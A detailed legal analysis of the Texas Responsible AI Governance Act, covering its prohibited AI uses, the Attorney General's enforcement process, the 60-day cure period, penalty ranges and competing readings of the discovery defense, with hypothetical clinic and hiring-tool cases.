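# Defenses against the Texas Attorney General under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act

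## What the law forbids and how a case proceeds

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans certain uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and leaves nearly all enforcement to the Texas Attorney General. Private citizens cannot sue under it. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (DLA Piper, 2025) counts Texas as the third US state with a comprehensive AI law, after Colorado and Utah. Ken Paxton was Attorney General when the act took effect. In November 2026, voters elected Nathan Johnson to succeed him, the first Democrat to win the office since 1994, according to *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026).

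The Act also gives companies two main protections and several lesser ones. After a written notice of violation, a company has 60 days to fix the violation before the Attorney General may sue. A court also cannot hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovered in one of four listed ways (the discovery defense). How much any of these protections matters depends first on what the Act forbids, because a company has little need for a defense if the Attorney General cannot prove a violation.

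### Who must comply

TRAIGA applies to anyone who does business or advertises in Texas, makes a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. A developer makes an AI system that is available in Texas, and a deployer puts one into use there. The enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), thinks this definition probably covers grammar checkers and recommendation algorithms as well as chatbots. The law can also apply to companies outside Texas. *With TRAIGA, Lone Star State Leans Into AI Governance Regulation* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, gives the example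 of a California startup that adapts a model for later sale to Dallas hospitals.

TRAIGA imposes few duties because it is a pared-down version of a much stricter bill, House Bill 1709, which State Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed first. The legislation database AGORA, in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, dates that bill to December 23, 2024. According to *Texas House Bill HB1709 Compare Versions* (Capriglione, 2025), it would have required companies with "high-risk" systems to guard against discriminatory results and deployers to write yearly impact assessments, but it exempted small businesses. Capriglione replaced it with House Bill 149, which LegiScan's *TX HB149* dates to March 14, 2025. The new bill, which became TRAIGA, kept a list of prohibited uses but dropped most of the duties and the small-business exemption.

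### The bans and their mental elements

Chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains the Act's bans. Some, such as the ban on "social scoring" of citizens, bind only governmental entities. Four apply to private companies, and violating any of them requires a particular state of mind.

Under section 552.052, no one may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to urge people to physically hurt or kill themselves, harm someone else, or commit a crime. If a chatbot talks a user into self-harm, the Attorney General must still show that the company aimed for it to do so. Norton Rose Fulbright warns that "harm" could be broad. Because the section lists crime separately, harm to another person might include a civil wrong such as financial loss. The Act's instruction to construe it broadly supports that reading but doesn't remove the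 requirement to prove an aim.

Section 552.055, the narrowest ban, covers only a system that someone develops or deploys with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution. A company nearly always has some other intent, such as making money. Most constitutional rights also restrain governments rather than businesses, and the section expressly creates no new rights. The ban therefore seems unlikely to cover an ordinary commercial product.

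The ban on discrimination is the one most likely to matter to employers, lenders and landlords. Section 552.056 forbids developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as a race, sex, age or religious group. The section doesn't require discrimination to be the sole intent, so a second, innocent purpose is no defense. A disparate impact, meaning results that fall more heavily on one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent, though Norton Rose Fulbright notes that it can still serve as evidence. DLA Piper contrasts this intent requirement with Colorado's law as it stood in 2025, which looked to a system's effects. The section doesn't cover insurers already subject to their own discrimination rules or the developers of their AI systems, and a federally insured bank counts as compliant if it follows banking law.

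Section 552.057, on sexual content, has two standards. For child sexual abuse material and unlawful sexual deepfakes, the test is again "sole intent", which protects the maker of a general image generator that some people abuse. The section also forbids anyone to "intentionally develop or distribute" a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child, but it is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to the conversations. If it applies only to developing or distributing, a company that knowingly releases a general chatbot could be in breach once the chatbot produces such a conversation. Requiring the company to have intended the conversations fits the rest of the chapter better, though the grammar permits the other reading.

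### Two duties that do not depend on bad intent

Under section 552.051(f), a health care provider that uses AI in relation to a service or treatment must tell the patient no later than the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. A provider can violate this rule just by forgetting. Norton Rose Fulbright doubts that a standard warning that AI "may" play a part would be enough, but suggests that a form signed at the start of service might be. The firm bases this suggestion on the House committee's summary of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. That support is weaker than it looks, because the committee's version allowed disclosure through such forms but the enacted section omits that sentence. The wording of the duty is also awkward, since the provider must tell patients that they are "interacting with" an AI system, which hardly describes software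 that reads a scan out of the patient's sight.

The other duty comes from section 503.001, the older Texas biometric law. Section 552.054 of TRAIGA mostly restrains governments, but its subsection (c) makes any violation of section 503.001 a violation of TRAIGA too. The biometric law forbids a business to capture a fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan or record of face geometry for a commercial purpose without informing the person and obtaining consent. The Attorney General does not have to show intent to harm. TRAIGA loosened the biometric law for companies that only train AI on such data, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. Under TRAIGA, a photograph online also does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public.

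This part of TRAIGA involves the most money. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over claims that it used facial recognition without consent. The article covers Paxton's suit against OpenAI, which he brought under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act rather than TRAIGA.

### From complaint to sanction

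A case normally starts with a consumer complaint. The Texas Legislature gave the Attorney General until September 1, 2026, to put a complaint form online. A separate provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), also requires a web page for AI complaints. The Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs people with AI complaints to the office's Privacy form and warns that complaints are open to the public. "Consumer" means a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, so an employee's complaint about software at work may not count.

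Once a complaint arrives through the form, the Attorney General may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. House Bill 1709 would have required reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. TRAIGA requires only the complaint. The Attorney General may ask for:

1. a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits;
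2. the type of data used to program or train it;
3. a high-level description of the categories of input data;
4. a high-level description of its outputs;
5. any metrics the company uses to evaluate performance;
6. any known limitations;
7. a high-level description of monitoring and user safeguards after deployment;
8. any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation.

Goodwin reads the list as an indirect record-keeping duty, since a company that has never compiled metrics or safeguards will have nothing to show. The phrase "high-level" limits four of the items, but the eighth lets the Attorney General seek more detail. None of the Act's protections blocks a demand, and a company may have to disclose its system's known faults before anyone has accused it of a violation.

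If the Attorney General concludes that a company has broken the Act, he must send it a written notice naming the provisions violated, whether or not anyone has complained. The notice starts a 60-day cure period, during which he may not sue. If the company cures the violation in that time and sends him the required written statement, he may not sue over it afterward.

Otherwise he may sue in the name of the state for a civil penalty, an injunction against further violation, and his costs. Most of the other protections apply only once he sues: the discovery defense, the rule on misuse by other people, the presumption of reasonable care, and the bar on penalties for undeployed systems. A defendant who believes in good faith that it has complied may also ask for an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment (a ruling on whether it broke the law). *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance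 Act*, the bill as Capriglione filed it, would have let any developer, distributor or deployer ask for that ruling. The enacted section gives the right to "a defendant in an action", so a company that disputes a notice cannot use it until the Attorney General sues.

The penalties depend on how the court classifies the violation.

| What the court finds | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A curable violation, or a breach of the written statement about a cure | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
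| An uncurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| A continued violation | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

At the daily rates, a violation that lasts a year would cost between $730,000 and $14.6 million. The Act has no rule for counting violations, and Goodwin points out that totals depend heavily on what a court treats as a single violation. If a court counted a separate uncurable violation for each of a hundred affected people, the penalties would total between $8 million and $20 million. The Act is equally unclear about which violations can be cured. House Bill 1709 applied the highest penalty range to uncurable violations and to any prohibited use that a company failed to cure in time. TRAIGA kept the amounts but dropped the reference to prohibited uses.

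A state agency may also sanction a company or professional it licenses, but only after a court has found a violation and the Attorney General has recommended further action. The agency may suspend or revoke the license, or impose probation, and may add a penalty of up to $100,000. Because these sanctions require a court finding, a defense that defeats liability in court also protects the license.

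### Undeployed systems, misuse by others and the testing program

Under section 552.105(f), the Attorney General may not sue "to collect a civil penalty" over an AI system that has not been deployed. The Attorney General can apparently still seek an injunction, because the section lists injunctions as a separate remedy and most of the Act's prohibitions cover development as well as deployment. Both of Capriglione's earlier drafts also barred only penalties, so the omission of injunctions is unlikely to be an oversight. Such a case would be difficult, because the Attorney General would have to prove the developer's intent from a product that nobody had used.

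It is less clear when deployment begins. The drafts protected systems that "remain isolated from customer interaction" and defined "deploy" as putting into effect or commercializing. The House committee removed the definition, and nothing replaced it. A trial with a few customers would have fallen outside the drafts' protection, but under the enacted wording a company could argue that a trial is not yet deployment. A developer also loses the protection when a customer deploys the system, because the protection depends on whether the system has been deployed, regardless of who deployed it.

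The rule on misuse was added at the same committee stage. A court may not find a defendant liable if "another person" uses the defendant's AI system in a way the chapter prohibits. The clearest case is a developer whose business customer uses its hiring tool to discriminate deliberately, though that developer would probably avoid liability anyway because it did not share the customer's intent. The rule matters more where intent is not an element, for example when a customer uses a developer's face recognition software without obtaining consent.

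It is doubtful that this defense covers misuse by ordinary users. The bans on private parties concern developing, deploying and distributing, so a person who gets a chatbot to describe a crime has arguably not used it in a way "prohibited by this chapter". The defense also requires no causal link between the misuse and the developer's violation. Read literally, it would excuse a developer's own separate violation whenever a customer had misused the system, which a court would be unlikely to accept.

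The state's testing program, which the Department of Information Resources runs, gives a company no immunity against a TRAIGA claim. An approved company may test an AI system for up to 36 months without the usual licenses, in return for quarterly reports, and the Attorney General may not pursue it for breaking a rule that the program has waived. Goodwin describes participants as shielded from enforcement over their activities in the program, but that is too broad. Section 553.051(e) forbids any waiver of the bans and disclosure duties in chapter 552 and lets the Attorney General enforce them during the test.

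### The presumption of reasonable care

Section 552.105(c) also protects defendants by creating a rebuttable presumption, one that the Attorney General can overturn with evidence, that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". It is unclear how this protection applies, because nothing in Chapter 552 requires reasonable care.

This came about through successive drafts. House Bill 1709 would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against foreseeable risks of discrimination, and would have presumed that they had done so if they carried out their listed duties. House Bill 149, as Capriglione filed it, dropped the duty of care but kept the presumption for companies that met "their duties in preventing violations" of the bans. The House committee then removed that condition, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis,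 leaving a presumption of reasonable care without a duty to use it.

The presumption of reasonable care probably adds little to the defense of an intent-based claim. Carelessness does not violate a ban that requires intent, and the Attorney General, as plaintiff, would ordinarily have to prove intent even without the presumption. The presumption could help a defendant more where intent is not an element. A hospital that missed one disclosure despite a sound procedure might argue that the presumption must mean something, since courts try to give every provision some effect, and that the legislature did not want to punish careful providers for isolated lapses. The phrase "as required under this chapter" is an obstacle to that argument, because the disclosure section requires the disclosure itself, however careful the provider has been.

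## Answering a notice of violation within 60 days

Under section 552.104 of chapter 552, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company that receives a notice of violation can prevent a suit by doing two things before the 60th day. It must cure the violation, and it must send the Attorney General a cure statement, a written statement that it has:

1. cured the alleged violation;
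2. provided documents that show how it did so;
3. made any necessary changes to its internal policies to reasonably prevent further violations.

The Attorney General may still sue unless the company both fixes the problem and sends the statement. The third item requires only necessary policy changes, though some summaries, such as Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025), list updated policies as a requirement. If an employee ignored a sound policy, the company might not need to change any policies.

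If the Attorney General gives notice on March 1, 2027, the 60th day after that is April 30, so the cure and the statement are due by April 29, and the state may sue from April 30. The period runs from the day he "provides" the notice, but it is unclear whether that means sending or delivery, so a careful company would count from the earlier date. The Act has no procedure for an extension, though the Attorney General need not sue immediately. A notice in March 2027 would come from Paxton's successor. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the new attorney general and governor have pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection.

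Sixty days may be too short to rebuild an AI system, especially for a company that did not develop it. Norton Rose Fulbright warns that the notice then works as a cease and desist order, because the company can comply only if it stops using the system.

### Cure, contest or prepare for suit

The Act provides no hearing before a suit. A company that thinks the Attorney General is wrong can send him evidence and hope that he drops the matter, but the 60 days keep running. Karl Bayer, a mediator, recommends mediation during this period, arguing that it could take place within days and help clear up technical misunderstandings (Bayer 2025). The Act does not require the Attorney General to take part, and Bayer concedes that the office may need internal guidelines or legislation before it can refer cases to a mediator.

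Contesting a notice can be expensive if the company is wrong. The Act does not suspend its daily penalties for a continued violation during the cure period, and 60 days of penalties would add $120,000 to $2.4 million.

A company can also dispute the accusation and cure anyway. The required statement refers to the "alleged" violation, so signing it is arguably not an admission. If the fix is cheap, this is probably the best course. George and Newman, two partners at the law firm Haynes Boone, find in their guide *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* that companies that engage early with the state's lawyers often get a better outcome. Doing both is harder when the accusation concerns intent. An employer that denies having meant to discriminate can withdraw its hiring software, but it would struggle to document that it cured an intention it says it never had.

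The remaining choice is to prepare for a lawsuit, mostly by gathering records of what the system was for and how the company tested it. Driscoll (2026) warns in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that a company with nothing documented has 60 days to build a defense. Some of this work may also support the discovery defense, whose text does not mention curing the violation.

Once the Attorney General sues, the company can also ask for an expedited hearing or declaratory judgment. Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid a lengthy proceeding. That may be optimistic, since the provision sets no deadline for the court and does not stop the daily penalties. A fast ruling would suit a legal dispute, such as whether a product counts as an AI system, better than a dispute over intent, where both sides need evidence.

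### The risks of a cure statement

Breaching the cure statement carries a separate penalty, at the same rate as a curable violation. A company can breach the statement by claiming a cure it has not made or by failing to keep to the statement later. The company has to say only that its policy changes "reasonably prevent" further violations, so one later lapse would not prove the statement false.

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), a consumer privacy law in force since July 2024, is stricter and allows 30 days for a cure. According to FindLaw's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure*, the company must state that any policy changes ensure that no such violations will recur. It must also confirm that it has told the affected consumer, if it has the contact details. TRAIGA does not require this confirmation.

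TRAIGA's penalty for breaching a statement to the attorney general is badly drafted. Section 552.105(a) makes a person liable if they violate the chapter "and [do] not cure the violation". Read strictly, a company that cured the original violation and later abandoned its new policy would owe nothing for the breach. The privacy law avoids this problem because Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.155* makes a person liable either for violating the law after the cure period or for breaching the statement. A court might well read TRAIGA the same way, since the breach penalty would otherwise cover little more than statements that were false when made.

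A company that commits a new violation apparently gets a new notice and another 60 days. By contrast, under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code § 604A.003*, someone who has already received one notice has no right to cure a later violation.

The cure statement may pose a greater risk in other lawsuits, because TRAIGA neither makes it confidential nor bars its use in them. Duane Morris notes that federal employment discrimination laws, unlike TRAIGA, allow claims based on unequal outcomes. A rejected applicant suing under one of those laws would want to see what the employer had told the state about its hiring software. The Attorney General could also try to use the statement in a suit under another Texas law.

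Texas's rules of evidence limit the use of settlement talks and later repairs to prove fault, but they allow other uses. A cure statement may not count as part of a settlement, because the statute requires it. Bayer believes that chapter 2009 of the Texas Government Code can keep early mediation talks confidential, but that protection may not cover the cure statement, which the company must give the Attorney General whether or not they mediate. It is safer for the statement to describe what the company changed without discussing fault.

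### Which violations a company can cure

The Act bars the Attorney General from suing over a violation that has been cured. It reserves its highest penalties for violations that the court "determines to be uncurable", but does not define "uncurable". The court decides this only after the Attorney General has sued, when the cure period is over. A company may therefore spend 60 days and a good deal of money trying to cure a violation that a judge later finds could not be cured.

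The section bars a suit if the company "cures the identified violation", whatever the Attorney General thinks of the cure. Bayer assumes that the Attorney General decides whether a company has cured, but the section doesn't say so. In practice he will sue if he is dissatisfied, and the company will then ask the court to enforce the bar. The expedited procedure may not help a company that admits a violation but says it has cured it, because the procedure is for defendants who believe that they have not violated the Act.

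Lawyers disagree about which violations can be cured. Taft's *AI Regulation Comes to Texas* gives "prohibited activities" as its example of uncurable violations. That reading is doubtful because the legislature dropped House Bill 1709's reference to prohibited uses from the penalty clause. It would also leave little to cure except missed disclosures and perhaps biometric violations, although the cure provision in section 552.104 covers the whole chapter.

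A company might argue that every AI violation is curable, because anyone with enough time and money can change software. Norton Rose Fulbright expects courts to reject this argument, since it would make the word "uncurable" meaningless. The firm thinks the line between curable and uncurable violations could depend on the severity of the violation, the time needed to fix it, or something else.

A more workable test would be whether the company can still undo the effects of the violation. A developer that withdraws a harmful chatbot before anyone uses it has arguably cured the violation, but it cannot do so if the chatbot has already caused a user's death. This test gives "curable" and "uncurable" distinct meanings that fit their ordinary use. No court has adopted it, and Driscoll reported in June 2026 that nobody had yet been sued under TRAIGA.

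Missing the 60-day deadline does not by itself make a violation uncurable. If a company fails to fix a curable violation, the penalty range is still $10,000 to $12,000, as Morgan Lewis and Duane Morris correctly state, and daily penalties may be added. The Attorney General has to ask a court for the penalty, and the higher range of $80,000 to $200,000 per violation applies only if the court finds the violation uncurable. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, got both points wrong in 2025 when it reported that the Attorney General may impose the higher range on any company that fails to fix a violation within 60 days.

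### Counting violations

The number of violations can matter more than the penalty range. Capriglione, the bill's author, told the IAPP that TRAIGA allows penalties per violation, much as Illinois's biometric privacy law did before 2024. Under that earlier Illinois law, each scan of a person could count separately, and businesses faced very large sums. In his example, an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denies policies to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. At TRAIGA's rates, that would come to $50 million to $60 million if the violations were curable and $400 million to $1 billion if they were not.

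The example fits the enacted law poorly. The discrimination ban has an exemption for insurers, and it requires intent, which a wrongful denial alone does not prove. Courts also tend to give little weight to what one legislator says about a law after it passes.

The wording of each provision is a better guide to the number of violations. Most of the bans forbid a person to "develop or deploy" a system with a certain aim, which suggests one violation per system, or perhaps one per deployment, however many people it affects. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told the IAPP that the prohibitions apply to developing, deploying or distributing systems for certain purposes, and that he expected much to depend on how the Attorney General handles individual cases. The health care duty instead requires the provider to disclose the use of AI to "the recipient of the service or treatment", so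 it is natural to count one violation per patient.

### A clinic that told its patients too late

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses AI software to help read scans and fails to tell 40 patients. It receives a notice of violation on March 1, 2027. By April 29, it has written to all 40, added a disclosure to its intake procedure, and sent the Attorney General copies with a cure statement.

The Attorney General could argue that the letters came too late to cure anything, because the clinic had to make each disclosure no later than the day treatment began. TRAIGA does not expressly allow late compliance, as other Texas laws do. Under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code § 323.003*, for instance, a person who complies within 30 days of the notice has cured the violation. TRAIGA also omits the privacy law's phrase limiting its penalty to violations "following the cure period", which suggests that a company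 owes nothing under that law for earlier violations if it stops in time.

The clinic has good answers. Section 552.104 applies to a person who "has violated" the Act as well as one who "is violating" it, so the legislature apparently expected companies to cure at least some finished violations. If missing the date always ruled out a cure, no provider could cure a missed disclosure. The clinic could also cite the other Texas laws as evidence of what "cure" normally means, along with Capriglione's statement to the IAPP that businesses will avoid penalties "as long as they fix the problem".

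The clinic's reading seems somewhat stronger, but a court might distinguish between patients. Someone still in treatment can use the information to ask questions or go elsewhere, while someone whose treatment has ended cannot. The possible penalties, leaving out any daily amounts, vary enormously:

| What the court finds | One violation in total | One violation per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic cured in time | $0 | $0 |
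| Curable, but the clinic did not cure | $10,000 to $12,000 | $400,000 to $480,000 |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 | $3.2 million to $8 million |

The clinic should send the letters even if it doubts that they will work. It owes nothing if the court considers the violations curable. If the court considers them uncurable, the clinic might owe a further $10,000 to $12,000 for wrongly stating that they were cured, which is small compared with the other sums.

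### Experience under the privacy law

The best evidence of how Texas treats cure periods comes from the TDPSA. George and Newman report that the Attorney General's office received hundreds of complaints in the law's first two months and quickly began cure discussions with many companies. About a year after the law took effect, the Attorney General announced that the office had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies in the past year and issued "dozens" of notices under the TDPSA. The announcement mentions only one suit under that law, so most notices had not led to a suit by then. The office did not say how many companies had cured, and some cases may still have been open or have lapsed.

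Companies seem to respond when the remedy is simple. In June 2024, the office told more than 100 data brokers (companies that trade in personal data) that they appeared to have broken a registration law, according to The Texas Lawbook (2025). The penalty was only $100 a day, capped at $10,000 a year. The Attorney General later reported more than 200 registered brokers, though some would presumably have registered anyway.

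The one suit concerned the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, which collected drivers' location data through other companies' phone apps. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) identifies it as the first suit by any state attorney general under a comprehensive privacy law. Paxton sent Arity a notice on November 29, 2024, alleging that it did not clearly tell consumers about its handling of sensitive data and processed their data without consent. The notice was public by December 13, halfway through the cure period, when Claims Journal's *Texas Accuses Allstate-Owned Arity of Data Privacy Violations* (2024) appeared.

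Paxton sued on January 13, 2025, 45 days after the notice. Under TRAIGA he would have had to wait until January 28. According to Metaverse Law, his petition alleged that Arity had failed to cure the violations within 30 days. CompliancePoint's *Texas AG Sues Allstate Insurance for Privacy Law Violations* also reports that the defendants had notice and did not cure, and counts five alleged violations. At least one would have been easy to fix. The digital rights group EFF, citing the law firm Husch Blackwell, noted that Arity could have met one duty by posting a line on its website saying it might sell sensitive data. Getting consent for data it had already collected would have been much harder.

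It is less clear who received the notice. Claims Journal and Metaverse Law describe a notice to Arity, but the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka writes that the "Allstate Defendants" were notified. The difference could matter under TRAIGA, which requires the Attorney General to notify "the person" he accuses. If he notified only a subsidiary and then sued its parent company, the parent could argue that its own 60 days had never begun.

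The Allstate case has not settled what counts as a cure. On April 10, 2025, Judge Vince Santini ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate and one of the Arity companies (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). The state appealed, and the justices seemed divided at a May 2026 hearing, which was also about jurisdiction (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026).

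## Proving that the company found the violation itself

If the 60 days pass without a cure and the Attorney General sues, a company can still avoid liability by showing that it discovered the violation itself. Under section 552.105(e)(2) of the Texas Legislature's enacted text, a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through:

- (A) feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
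- (B) testing, including adversarial or red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave);
- (C) following guidelines set by applicable state agencies;
- (D) an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

The Act names one framework, the Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in July 2024. A company may instead follow another nationally or internationally recognized framework.

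### Three readings of the framework condition

The actual wording of (D) is harder to follow. It begins with "if the defendant substantially complies with", then refers to the frameworks, and ends with "an internal review process". Lawyers have read this in three ways.

Many summaries treat compliance with the NIST framework as a defense by itself, including Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* (2025), and Morgan Lewis's summary. Burns (2026), in *TRAIGA Readiness for Lawyers*, gave Texas lawyers the same advice after the Act took effect. On this reading, a company that followed the framework would not have to discover the violation.

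Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* lists the four routes and then adds "provided that" the company substantially complies with a framework. This seems to make compliance a condition of all four routes, though the condition could apply only to the last. Norton Rose Fulbright clearly attaches the condition only to internal review.

The grammar favors Norton Rose Fulbright's review-only reading. Without the condition, the provision covers a defendant who "discovers a violation of this chapter through" an "internal review process", which makes sense. The stand-alone reading gives the words "an internal review process" no function. DLA Piper's 2025 alert quotes (D) as a separate safe harbor, which leaves those words at the end of the quotation, unconnected to the rest of the sentence. The problem with the all-routes reading is that the condition is inside (D),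 and the word "or" separates (D) from the other three items.

There is also a sensible reason to demand more of internal reviews. Any company could claim after the fact that a review had found the problem, while feedback and tests usually leave evidence that a court can check.

A court could still disagree. Item (D) starts with "if the defendant", as though it began a separate defense, and a judge might think the legislature wanted to reward companies for adopting the NIST framework. Pozza, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, suggest a compromise that treats compliance as a fourth way to discover a violation. This at least keeps the discovery requirement, but it too ignores the internal review.

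The Act presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they follow a framework. Ogletree Deakins says that following a framework may create this presumption, and Best Lawyers repeats the idea, but that interpretation has less support.

### Where the wording came from

The Texas defense is based on Colorado's 2024 AI act. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a Colorado defendant had to show that it "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, red teaming or similar means. The defendant also had to comply with a risk framework. The bill as introduced already required both compliance and measures to discover and correct violations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *SB24-205* (2024).

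House Bill 149, as Capriglione filed it, borrowed much of the Colorado wording. The Texas Legislature's text of that bill gave an "affirmative defense" to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. One item in the defense read "an internal review process; and is otherwise in compliance with" a framework. The words "is otherwise in compliance" cannot grammatically follow "through", so in the filed bill they probably continued the main sentence and applied to every route, as in Colorado.

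The House committee then rewrote the defense. LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB149 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that it:

- dropped the label "affirmative defense";
- removed the requirement to cure;
- changed "in compliance" to "substantially complies";
- placed the framework condition directly before "an internal review process".

In the bill that the House passed, also published by the Texas Legislature, the defense has the same wording as in the law now in force. The last change supports the review-only reading, since the committee replaced a condition that probably covered every route with a narrower one. The Attorney General could reply that the committee was only correcting a badly punctuated sentence.

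Colorado's courts will offer no guidance on this point. The governor signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, before the 2024 act had taken effect, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes the affirmative defenses. The new law adds a 60-day cure period, but only for civil penalties and only until 2030.

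### When discovery counts

TRAIGA sets no date by which the company must discover the violation, but a court would almost certainly reject a defense based on learning of it from the Attorney General's notice. Read literally, the notice could count as feedback under (A), because the Attorney General is an "other person who believes a violation has occurred". But he must send a notice before every suit, so this reading would give every defendant a defense.

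A harder case is a company that receives a civil investigative demand, tests its system in response and finds the violation before any notice arrives. This fits the wording of (B), and nothing in the Act excludes it. A test during the cure period also fits the wording, but the Attorney General would argue that a company cannot discover a violation he has already told it about.

The defense also refers to discovering "a violation", without expressly requiring it to be the violation in the lawsuit. Under a literal reading, a hospital that found one missed disclosure would have a defense to every other claim under the Act. A court would probably require the two violations to match.

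It is less clear whether the company must stop the violation. Norton Rose Fulbright describes the defense as protecting companies that "discover and cure" violations, while noting that the Act sets no period for the cure. Burns likewise expects a company to take corrective action after a test. Corrective action is advisable, but the enacted defense does not require it, and courts usually assume that a legislature deletes words on purpose.

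Still, the result of reading the defense literally is hard to accept. The defense prevents any finding of liability, so a company that found a violation and continued it might escape an injunction as well as a penalty. A court could avoid this by treating the conduct after the discovery as a new violation. Where a ban requires intent, continuing after the discovery would also be strong evidence of intent.

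The burden of proof probably falls on the company. Davis Polk calls the provision an affirmative defense, as do Ferraro and Saber (2025) in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, and a defendant normally has to plead and prove an affirmative defense. The company also has the evidence of what it found and when. The same section expressly creates a presumption of reasonable care, which suggests that the legislature would have been as explicit here if it had wanted to help defendants with proof. A company could still argue that the committee shifted the burden to the state when it dropped the label "affirmative defense".

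### Discovering one's own intent

Most of the bans on private companies require intent, and discovering one's own intention is an odd idea. A sole proprietor who sets a hiring tool to reject older applicants already knows this before any test. A company can, in a sense, discover its own intent through testing, because the people it acts through do not all know the same things.

The company needs a defense only if a recruiter's intent counts as the company's, because otherwise it has not violated the ban. But if the intent counts, the Attorney General can argue that the recruiter's knowledge does too, which would mean the company knew about the violation from the start and could not have discovered it later.

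The company's best answer is that this argument would make the defense almost useless against the bans that require intent. The filed bill supports this answer because its defense covered only violations of Subchapter B, which then contained the prohibited uses but not the disclosure duties. Most of the prohibitions that applied to private companies required intent, so the drafters apparently thought that a company could discover an intentional violation.

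A court could reach the same result by attributing the recruiter's intent to the company but dating the company's discovery from when someone outside the scheme, with authority to act on it, found out. This reasoning would be much less convincing if the chief executive had ordered the discrimination. The defense is easier to apply when the violation doesn't require intent, as when a hospital's review finds that some patients never received their disclosures.

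### A hiring tool that rejects applicants over 50

Suppose a recruiting team sets an AI screening tool to reject applicants over 50. In May 2027, the company's security staff run a red-team test with pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year. The tool rejects the older applicant in every pair, and the staff trace this to the team's setting. The company removes the setting, but the Attorney General later sends a notice and sues, arguing that nobody can cure the earlier rejections.

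TRAIGA's discrimination ban probably covers hiring. Shook, Hardy & Bacon writes that the Act does not cover job applicants, and Greenberg Traurig writes that employment uses fall outside it, because of how the Act defines a "consumer". But the discrimination ban does not use that word.

Route (B) fits these facts best. The Attorney General might object that the test revealed only an unequal result, which does not by itself prove intent, and that the staff found the actual violation by looking at the settings. That distinction seems too fine, since the test led them to the settings.

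Route (A) would apply only if someone, such as a recruiter, the tool's developer or a rejected applicant, had told the company about the problem. Route (C) would apply only if the company had found the setting by following a state agency's guidelines. Morgan Lewis thinks these may eventually include guidelines from the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, a new advisory body. Pozza and colleagues point out that the Council cannot issue binding guidance, but (C) does not expressly require the guidelines to be binding.

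Now suppose that there was no test and an internal auditor found the setting. The company would have to use (D) and prove that it substantially complied with a framework, unless it could argue that the audit was itself "testing". Morgan Lewis and Greenberg Traurig both mention audits alongside testing, but the Act does not. The argument is reasonable if the auditor ran sample résumés through the tool, but weak if the auditor only read settings and emails. If that counted as testing, nearly every internal review would be a test and the framework condition would be pointless.

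The three readings give these results, assuming that the court accepts that a company can discover its own recruiters' intent:

| Facts | Stand-alone reading | All-routes reading | Review-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team test, no framework | Defense | No defense | Defense |
| Red-team test, framework followed | Defense | Defense | Defense |
| Internal audit, no framework | No defense | No defense | No defense |
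| Internal audit, framework followed | Defense | Defense | Defense |
| No discovery, framework followed | Defense | No defense | No defense |

The dispute therefore matters to companies that find a violation through testing but don't follow a framework, and to companies that follow a framework but don't find the violation themselves. A company that follows a framework and finds the violation through testing has the defense under every interpretation of the statute.

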